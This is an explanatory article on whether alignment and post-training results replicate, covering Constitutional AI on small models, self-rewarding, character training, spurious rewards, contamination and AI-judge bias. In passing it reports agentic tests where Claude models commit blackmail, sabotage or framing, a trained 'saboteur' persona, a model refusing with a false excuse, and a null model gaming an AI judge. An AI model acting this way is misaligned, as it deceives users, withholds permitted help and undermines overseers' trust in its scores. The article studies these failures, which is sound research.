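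A thousand examples appear to be enough to teach a strong base model the tone and layout of an assistant's answers, and a few dozen more can teach it to hold a conversation. A small set can also bring out multi-step reasoning in a model that is already good at mathematics, if the examples show the working. Small sets add little factual knowledge, and larger ones have not reliably added much either. Extra data has made the clearest difference in mathematics, both in the Tülu 3 experiments and on the hardest problems in the s1 comparison.

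## Do self-alignment results hold when outsiders repeat them?

The promising results for Constitutional AI, SELF-ALIGN and SALMON came from the teams that invented these methods, which tested them on models of roughly 50 to 70 billion parameters. Most outsiders have far less computing power, and Anthropic never released the models from its study. Outsiders therefore cannot *reproduce* the Constitutional AI result (repeat it with the original data and code), but they can try to *replicate* it (test the same claim with new data, code or models).

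Replications on small open-weight models have found that the method can make them less harmful, though the benefit varies greatly between models. Some replications used a stronger model for work that the model being trained does itself in the original method.

### Constitutional AI on a small model

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) applied both stages of Constitutional AI to Meta's Llama 3 8B, using principles and harmful questions that Anthropic had published. Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of its own rewritten answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o then chose the less harmful of two new answers to each question, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of those choices.

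After this training, Llama 3 complied with 42% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful instructions, down from 71%. Its average score on MT-Bench fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of ten. Most of the loss came on follow-up questions, where the score dropped by a full point, compared with 0.2 on opening questions.

Zhang suggests that the model lost marks by declining toxic questions, but MT-Bench consists of ordinary tasks such as writing, mathematics and coding. One of Zhang's examples points to another possible cause. Asked which bank robbers had been most effective over the years, the model gave two answers. The first claimed that it could not provide information because the question would take an immense amount of research, and the second warned that bank robbery is a serious crime. GPT-4o, told to compare the answers only for toxicity and bias, chose the first, even though its excuse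 was false. Training on thousands of such choices could make a model evasive in general.

The procedure also differed from Anthropic's in almost every part:

| | Anthropic, 2022 | Zhang, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the first answers | Trained by RLHF to be helpful | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on answers written by GPT-4 |
| Judge of harmlessness | Usually a model with pretraining only | GPT-4o |
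| AI comparisons of harmlessness | 182,831 | About 5,000 |
| Human comparisons of helpfulness | 135,296 | None |
| Final training | Reward model and reinforcement learning | DPO |

Anthropic's model kept training on examples of helpfulness while it learned to be harmless, whereas Zhang describes training only on answers to toxic questions once the constitutional stages began. The lower MT-Bench score may therefore come from leaving out the helpfulness examples. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also supplied much of the supervision, so the fall from 71% to 42% does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model can align itself using only its own judgement. It is also unclear which stage caused the fall, because Zhang gives no scores for the model between the two stages.

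### Does self-improvement depend on size?

Some of the final model's answers did not end properly. One closed by wishing the user a great day and inviting further questions, then repeated these phrases over and over. Zhang calls this *model collapse*, a term for models degrading after training on generated text. Many of the rewritten answers in the training data contained strings of repeated emojis, and Zhang concluded that the model had learned to repeat itself from them. This is plausible, but Zhang did not test it by cleaning the data and retraining the model.

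Zhang also suggests that self-improvement is an emergent property that appears only in larger models, as some researchers believe reasoning and mathematical ability do. Results from a single model cannot support this, and testing it would require applying the same recipe to models of several sizes. The comparison with Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model does not isolate the effect of size, because the data, judge and training method also differ.

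Larger models also repeat themselves. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) tested two models on requests that tended to cause repetition. After DPO training meant to fix the problem, the 29-billion-parameter model still repeated itself in 8.7% of answers and the 7-billion-parameter model in 3.6%. The training used only about 6,000 examples but reduced repetition considerably in the larger model, so the problem may have more to do with the data than with a lack of capacity.

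*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) nevertheless cites the Llama 3 result as evidence that the extra synthetic data can make "smaller models" collapse.

There is some evidence that fairly small models can judge answers usefully. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), researchers in Shanghai gave Llama 2 Chat 13B a single broad principle, such as doing what is best for humanity. The model answered each question itself, criticised other answers using its own as a reference, and then picked the best one. Models trained on its choices with reinforcement learning improved significantly on benchmarks. But Meta had already trained this judge on human preferences, so the method still relied on earlier human supervision.

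### The same method on four models

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) compared four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had each model criticise and rewrite its answers to 90 harmful requests, as in Constitutional AI's first stage, but did no training.

All four models had already been trained as assistants and would normally refuse many of these requests. To test self-critique alone, the researchers first suppressed the refusals with *abliteration*, which removes a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing.

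The two Llama-based models improved most. One of them, which had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, removed all harmful content in several of the six categories of request, though each category had only 15 prompts. Llama 3.1's critiques often identified an answer as harmful, but the model then added a warning without removing the harmful content. Critiques from Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often missed the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

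Chacón Menke and Tan put these differences down to architecture and reasoning ability. But abliteration had damaged some of the models more than others:

| Test | Llama 3.1 | Gemma-2 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgements | 60.2 → 59.4 | 73.7 → 71.8 | 73.7 → 53.7 |
| Recognising illegal activities | 86.0 → 83.8 | 88.6 → 81.3 | 89.8 → 82.1 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 → 74.9 | 84.2 → 85.4 | 83.7 → 74.5 |

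Guessing would score about 50% on the moral judgements, so Qwen-2.5 had almost lost the ability to make them in that format. It nearly always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong, but it could still pick out harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. Its poor critiques may be weak evidence of how well an undamaged Qwen would write them.

Damage is a weaker explanation for Gemma-2, which lost only two points on moral judgements. But unlike the other models, it wrote its critiques without being told to act as an ethical evaluator, because it has no separate place for such instructions and putting them in the user's message had made its answers more harmful.

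Even with these problems, the study is evidence against the idea that size alone determines how well a model can correct itself. The models were all about as large as Zhang's, but some corrected themselves much better than others.

### What does AI feedback add?

Constitutional AI's second stage depends on the idea that training on an AI's preferences improves a model beyond what it learned from example answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute tested this idea for general instruction-following in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024).

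Many open models had followed the same path. Developers fine-tuned them on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on preferences from the stronger GPT-4, and reported a large improvement. Sharma and colleagues suspected that much of it came from the change of teacher. Using questions from ShareGPT, they trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families in three ways:

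- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to all the questions.
- SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the questions, then DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest.
- SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the questions.

The researchers measured how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of text-davinci-003. Training on GPT-4's preferences after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on GPT-3.5's answers usually raised this win rate by more than ten percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the preferences, the preferences added little or nothing. The researchers found much the same with Anthropic's Claude in GPT-4's place.

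The test should have favoured preference training, because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the preferences and judged the results. Sharma and colleagues use a toy problem with 100 possible answers to suggest why it still did not win. The teacher's answers usually rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Feedback can show the student which of its own poor answers are best, but copying the teacher takes it straight to much better ones.

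The base model mattered too. Llama 7B gained little from GPT-4's feedback, so the researchers gave it the preference data they had built from Mistral 7B's answers. Llama's win rate was 47.6% with Mistral's data and 45.0% with its own. Mistral's was 68.5% with Llama's data and 71.1% with its own. Swapping the data barely changed either result, which suggests that the difference lay in the models.

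Sharma and colleagues' result does not refute Constitutional AI, because they did not measure harmlessness and they compared feedback with answers from a stronger teacher, which self-alignment is meant to do without. They also warn against applying the result to human feedback, because people are often better at judging answers than at writing them. But for a developer with access to a strong model, the study suggests training on its answers first, then checking whether its preferences add anything.

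### Models that reward themselves

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) removes the outside judge as well. A model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains with DPO on the resulting pairs. The improved model then repeats the process. The original paper reported that the model got better at both answering and judging over successive rounds, but said the improvement would probably level off in practice.

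*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a version of this as a baseline for its own method, which scores answers with DPO's implicit reward instead of asking the model to judge them. On two open models, Zephyr 7B and a Llama 3 8B model, both methods had lower length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2 in the third round than in the second. Both models had already been through a round of DPO, so the drop came in the fourth round by the original paper's count, and that paper reported only three. The result fits the expectation that gains run out, though reusing the same prompts in every round may have made them run out sooner.

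Researchers disagree about whether the judge improves. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes Meta-Rewarding, a later method based on the view that self-rewarding does too little to improve the judge. If the judge doesn't improve along with the answers, its feedback stops being informative and the model learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Meta-Rewarding has the same model grade its own grading and also trains on those grades.

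Another reason for caution about repeated rounds is that rising scores can mostly reflect longer answers. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used a similar training loop, but with a separate reward model, so it did not test self-rewarding directly. Without a length penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers were almost three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round. Its raw win rate had risen quickly, but adjusted for length, it was only 12%.

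A recent theoretical paper, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), offers guarantees for a simplified version in which the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer:

$$r_t(y\mid x) = \log \pi_{\theta_t}(y\mid x).$$

$\pi_{\theta_t}$ is the model at round $t$. If it gives answer A twice the probability of answer B, A's reward is higher by $\log 2$, about 0.69, and training makes A more likely still. This makes the model more consistent, which helps if its most likely answers are also its best but reinforces mistakes if they are wrong. The reward also tends to favour short answers, since every extra token lowers the total probability, so the theory does not explain why answers grew longer in practice.

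### Rebuilding character training in the open

Anthropic uses a variant of Constitutional AI to give Claude a particular character, but it has not published the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built an open version in *Open Character Training*. One of the researchers works at Anthropic, so the project is not fully independent, but anyone can download its code, data and models.

They began with the assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, and wrote constitutions for 11 personas. Each constitution is a list of about ten first-person statements, such as a humorous persona's promise to find "thoughtful ways to introduce levity". A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acted as the teacher and answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its context. The student model answered the same prompts without the constitution, and they then used DPO to train it to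 prefer the teacher's answers.

The student then generated 10,000 reflections on its character, including biographies of itself, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tuned it on this material. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant generated a biography in which its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, and had an AI judge identify the trait. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so the same constitution had led different models to similar characters. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also been the teacher, so it may have been especially good at recognising traits expressed in its own style.

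The researchers also report that the new characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters set by a system prompt or by steering the model's internal activity, with little or no loss on standard benchmarks. Even a 4-billion-parameter model benefited from training on its own writing, which is further evidence against a simple size limit, although all three student models had first learned from a stronger model. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections, which made collapse less severe.

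Character is also different from harmlessness. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and its sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all declined to help, each in its own manner. But the same procedure also produced a saboteur, one of the 11 personas, that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

The first step of this method resembles SELF-ALIGN, but none of Maiya and colleagues, Zhang, Chacón Menke and Tan, or Sharma and colleagues retrained Dromedary. Their studies all started from assistants or used a stronger model, so they do not test Sun and colleagues' central claim that a base model can be aligned without either.

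### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

A model may behave well on requests like those in its training and badly elsewhere. The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). In their tests, the model acts as an agent with a goal and has an opportunity to pursue it through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct after different kinds of further training.

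| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good conduct alone helped surprisingly little, even though they closely resembled the tests. To get answers with more reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and oppose deception. As in SELF-ALIGN, they removed these instructions before training.

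The advice data worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with about 1/28 as much text. This is the clearest case of training carrying over to a different situation, because Claude advised a person facing a dilemma in the training chats but had to act itself in the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour.

Most of the benefit came from having Claude carefully revise its draft advice using the relevant part of Anthropic's detailed constitution. Without this revision, the misconduct rate was 19%. In Constitutional AI, by contrast, written critiques had made almost no difference for large models.

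In separate experiments that started from a base model, Kutasov and colleagues trained on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the study's tests, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But the improvement did not carry over to situations far from that training, where it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

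Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing from within the same company, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found a few kinds of training that carried over to particular tests, after others had failed, and who say that their tests cannot rule out misconduct elsewhere. Lindsey was writing after Claude and other AI systems had been involved in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems.

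Outsiders cannot rerun the Claude experiments because they require Anthropic's models, training environments and data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that undocumented details may matter and that other base models may respond differently, and they call for other laboratories to replicate the work. SIGMA, the project at Apple and Johns Hopkins, gives some independent support, because its chat-only training on dilemmas also reduced misconduct by an agent. Related work at Anthropic by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) is easier to check because its code is public. They trained models on documents about a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents described.

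OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at traits such as truthfulness, broadly improved a model's conduct, but it withheld its data. For *Beneficial Trait RL* (December 2026), Samyani and Jozdien wrote their own scenarios and used them to train OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. The benefits carried over to subjects outside the training data and to other alignment tests, and the model better resisted prompts that pushed it into a bad persona. The effects were much weaker on two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Inkling-2-Small. The researchers suspect that their data was not good enough for these newer models, which also had less room to improve.

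The table sets the main claims beside the models on which people retested them.

| Claim | Retested on | What held | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI makes a model less harmful | Llama 3 8B (Zhang) | Compliance with harmful requests fell from 71% to 42% | MT-Bench score fell; some answers became repetitive |
| A model can find and correct harm in its own answers | Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Chacón Menke and Tan) | Llama-based models improved substantially | Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often missed the harm |
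| AI feedback improves on SFT | Five families of base model (Sharma and colleagues) | Usually a large gain after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers | Little or no gain after SFT on GPT-4's answers |
| A model can improve by rewarding itself | Zephyr 7B and a Llama 3 8B model (*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*) | Gains ran out, as the original paper expected | Scores fell in the third round |
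| A constitution can shape a model's character | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B (Maiya and colleagues) | Three models converged on similar characters | The students needed a stronger teacher |
| Chat training on ethical dilemmas improves an agent's conduct | Qwen 3.6-27B, with a related method (SIGMA) | Misconduct fell sharply | Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the Claude experiments |
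| Training on good traits carries over broadly | GPT-OSS-20B and two other open models (Samyani and Jozdien) | Broad improvement on GPT-OSS-20B | Much weaker effects on the other two |

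## What makes an alignment result hard to reproduce?

When a method works less well for a second team, the original claim may be wrong, or the two teams may have done different things without realising it. Zhang's test of Constitutional AI on Llama 3 changed almost every part of the procedure, so it could not show which explanation was right. In better-documented cases, researchers have traced the problem to code that papers did not describe, models that companies had withdrawn, tests that were too small, and base models with unusual behaviour. Many of these cases come from work on mathematical reasoning, where answers are either right or wrong, so a failed result is easier to spot.

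### Details missing from the paper

RLHF has long been hard to reproduce outside the large laboratories. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* by rebuilding an OpenAI experiment from 2020 that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They chose summarisation over the broader task of following instructions because summaries are short, which makes training faster, and because their faults are much easier to see than those in 800 lines of generated code. A bad summary usually omits, misstates or invents details.

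OpenAI had published its data and code for this experiment. Huang and colleagues used the data but wrote new code and trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, so their study was, strictly speaking, a replication. They list 25 details that a team would need to know, many of them too small to appear in a typical paper.

One detail is how the training program handles the special token that marks the end of a text. The program trains on batches of examples that must all be the same length, so it fills out the short ones with padding, which the training ignores. Programmers commonly use the end-of-text token as padding. The training then ignores the real endings too, and the model often keeps writing after its summary is complete.

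Another detail is dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm OpenAI used, compares a token's probability before and after each update. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time, so the comparison is wrong even before the first update. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

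Researchers trying to reproduce OpenAI's summarization model had to guess some steps. OpenAI's model generated a million summaries during training, but the training set has only 116,722 posts, so they assumed that OpenAI reshuffled and reused the posts about eight times. OpenAI's paper and code also disagree about how widely to spread the reward model's starting weights. The paper gives $1/(d+1)$ and the code gives $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the width of the model. If both are standard deviations, they differ by a factor of about 45 for a width of 2,048.

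With these details settled, the main trends from 2020 reappeared. Larger models wrote summaries closer to the human ones after SFT, and they also did better after reinforcement learning. Larger reward models predicted people's choices more accurately (62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% across the three sizes). With GPT-3.5 as judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

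The team repeated the training with four random *seeds*, numbers that fix a run's random choices. Two of the runs with the smallest model went badly wrong, and one model began leaving out the spaces between words. These runs scored higher than the others on the quantity that training maximises, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. A team that ran the smallest model only once could have reported a success or a failure, depending on the seed.

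### Models that no longer exist

Distillation projects often depend on a company's online service, which the company can close. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody can repeat how that model generated Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and answers. Anyone can still train on the original data, but researchers cannot generate a second set to see how much Alpaca's results depended on chance, or change the prompt to see its effect.

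The loss affects tests as well as training data. Several studies measured progress by how often a judge preferred a new model's answers to those of text-davinci-003. Researchers can still compare new models with its saved answers to the old questions, but they can no longer get its answers to new ones. An open-weight teacher such as GLM 4.5 Air, which the open version of character training used, avoids this problem as long as somebody keeps a copy of the weights.

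### Thirty questions are too few

A test score is an estimate based on a sample of questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of all such questions correctly, its score on $n$ of them has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that scores 50% on a 30-question test such as AIME, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 18 points either way, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%. With 80 questions, the number in the Vicuna test, the interval is about 11 points either way, and with 500 it is a little over 4.

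Running the test again helps with only part of this error. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving question $i$ and each question gets $K$ attempts, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}{nK}.$$

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 15 questions of a 30-question test and a 10% chance on the other 15. Its score on this test varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, and averaging ten runs cuts this to 1.7. But the uncertainty about how it would do on other questions of the same kind falls only from 9.1 points to 7.5, because every run uses the same 30 questions.

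In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open-weight reasoning models with 20 random seeds each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on five computing clusters with different processors moved its AIME score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over several seeds.

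They then retested published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds for the smallest tests. The table gives average scores before and after each model's extra training. AIME 2025 is newer, so developers had less opportunity to tune their models to it.

| Model | Extra training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 31.3 | 22.3 → 22.7 |
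| DeepScaleR, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 |
| LIMR, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| s1.1, 7B | SFT on a teacher's reasoning | 12.3 → 19.0 | 7.3 → 21.0 |
| OpenThinker, 7B | SFT on a teacher's reasoning | 12.3 → 30.5 | 7.3 → 26.0 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the Open-RS models, despite reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. LIMR's ten-point gain on the 2024 problems disappeared on those from 2025. DeepScaleR's gains held up on both sets, as did those from SFT on a stronger model's reasoning. The SFT result supports the finding that about a thousand worked solutions can improve a model's mathematics, but it does not show that SFT is the better method in general, because the SFT models learned from a much stronger teacher.

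### Random rewards that seemed to work

Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training in which a program, instead of a reward model, checks each answer. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In the usual algorithm, GRPO, the model writes a group of $G$ answers to a question, and answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the training signal

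$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If two of four answers are correct, the correct ones get $+1$ and become more likely, and the wrong ones get $-1$ and become less likely.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse and worse ones. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then a standard choice for such research, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before training.

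| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards given at random) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format, correct or not | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but training with them produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The effect mostly disappeared in other model families. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 either did not improve or got worse with random rewards.

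Shao and colleagues also reran two recent methods, one that trains on a single example and one that rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for other models. Anyone who tested these methods only on Qwen would have credited the training signal for improvements that depended heavily on the model.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers were right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

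Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen a habit because of *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, typically to within 20% of its old value. A token with probability 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping restrains it equally in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping then restrains only decreases, so tokens that the model already favours become more likely on average. Without clipping, the average gain disappeared, though some runs still rose or fell sharply by chance.

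A toy experiment by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also found this bias. When two actions were equally good, GRPO drifted towards whichever one the model had preferred at the start, while a simpler algorithm did not. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping does not explain the gains. In its account, stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce.

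### Had the model seen the questions?

Another explanation is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let it continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete questions correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the questions in a benchmark released after the model.

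Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. They concluded that random rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which this training activates memorised answers at the expense of reasoning. In the original study, the gains from random and incorrect rewards had also largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models.

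The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is strong, but contamination may not account for the whole effect. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards could also produce large gains on newly generated problems. They used OLMo 2, whose developers had published checkpoints (copies of the model saved at many points during training). They trained two of these, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after a switch to more selective data, on the same answers with the same random rewards.

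The later checkpoint gained more. Its best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the earlier checkpoint's best run reached only 14%. Over 16 runs, the later checkpoint gained an average of 4.5 or 13.7 points, depending on which answers were used for training, and the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. The selective data included material aimed at particular tasks, so the later checkpoint may have already trained on similar exercises, even if not on these ones.

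Mao and colleagues conclude that the result depends on the reward and on what the model is ready to learn. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise links conflicting results in this field to how well a model already suits the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, treats the cause as an open question.

### A low starting score

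A reported gain also depends on the score measured before training. In an online critique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argued that most had understated how good the original models were. *Spurious Rewards* reported a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose study Prabhu helped to lead, had measured 64.3%. From that higher starting score, the model trained with random rewards would have gained 6.5 points instead of 21.4.

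That subtraction is not quite fair because it compares scores from two different test setups. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score too. A fair comparison would test both models the same way, which requires the trained model's weights. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their weights and every model answer used to calculate a reported score.

In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team examined the problem of differing starting scores and reported that the results held across several prompts. The team also found that the untrained model's score depended heavily on the wording around the question, ranging from 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt to 68.8% with meaningless Latin placeholder text. The placeholder text raised the score more than any of the task-related prompts did.

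This reply partly supports the critics. Models trained with three of the prompts ended at similar scores despite starting from 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, so training added less when the prompt was better. A random reward and a meaningless prompt both brought out an ability that the model had not shown with the default prompt. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their abstract to warn that large gains on Qwen can come from rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

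### When another model does the marking

AI judges introduce their own errors, the best known being a preference for long answers. In a 2024 test by AlpacaEval's developers, the same GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was told to answer more briefly or at greater length. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

This bias can make a harmless coding choice look like a change in quality. When Huang and colleagues added an optional step that rescales the rewards during training, the summaries became shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often.

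Judges can also approve answers with no content. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 86.5%, higher than that of any real assistant at the time. Training a model to maximise a judge's score could lead it to exploit similar weaknesses, even if the developer is honest. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

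Changing the judge can change the result even for mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study of MATH-500 found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as the judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, a model that answers half the questions correctly would score about 45% with the rule-based checker and 59% with the language model judge. Four configurations of common rule-based checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of correct answers written in different ways.

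Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models together provide about as much information as two independent judges.

### A public claim that outsiders could not confirm

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the world's best open-source model. It was a version of Llama 3.1 70B that was supposed to notice and correct its own mistakes as it reasoned. The announcement spread widely, along with scores that rivalled those of the leading closed models.

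Within days the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that the published weights performed worse than Meta's original Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a privately hosted version. That version performed better, but testers cannot confirm which model a private service is running, so the results could not show whether the upload was at fault.

In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published the data, the code and an account of what had gone wrong. A bug in the evaluation code had inflated some scores. Correcting it lowered the MATH score from almost 80% to about 70%. If the team had released the data and code with the announcement, outsiders could have found the bug sooner.

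### Why claims outrun checks

Checking a result convincingly usually takes many training runs, even though the original claim can rest on a single successful one. To replicate one OpenAI paper, Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes through three stages with four seeds, which took at least 36 runs. Researchers have little incentive to do this work, because it will probably either confirm what readers already believed or produce a negative result that the original team can attribute to a difference in setup.

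Surprising results attract attention. The seven papers in Chandak and colleagues' critique each drew from about 50,000 to more than 500,000 views on the social network X. But a result that contradicts most earlier evidence is also more likely to come from an error than one that agrees with it.

Leaderboards also create a selection effect, even when every team is honest. If 20 teams each try a method that does nothing and test it once on 30 questions, where scores vary by 5.5 points from run to run, the luckiest team will on average see a gain of about 10 points. That team is more likely to publish than the other 19. Repeated tuning against the same public test makes this worse, and Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that such tuning explains why several gains on AIME 2024 failed to carry over to AIME 2025.

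Publicity can also speed up a correction. People began testing Reflection 70B's claims within days because the claims were widely known and the model's weights were public. A modest claim about a little-known model might have gone uncorrected for years.

### What makes checking easier

Some remedies are easy to adopt. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running small tests with at least ten seeds and reporting the spread alongside the average. They also recommend tuning settings separately for each model, so that the baseline is tuned as carefully as the new method. Because the same settings had given different scores on different machines, they released their software as a ready-made package that runs on rented processors. Shao and colleagues mainly advise testing a training method on more than one family of models.

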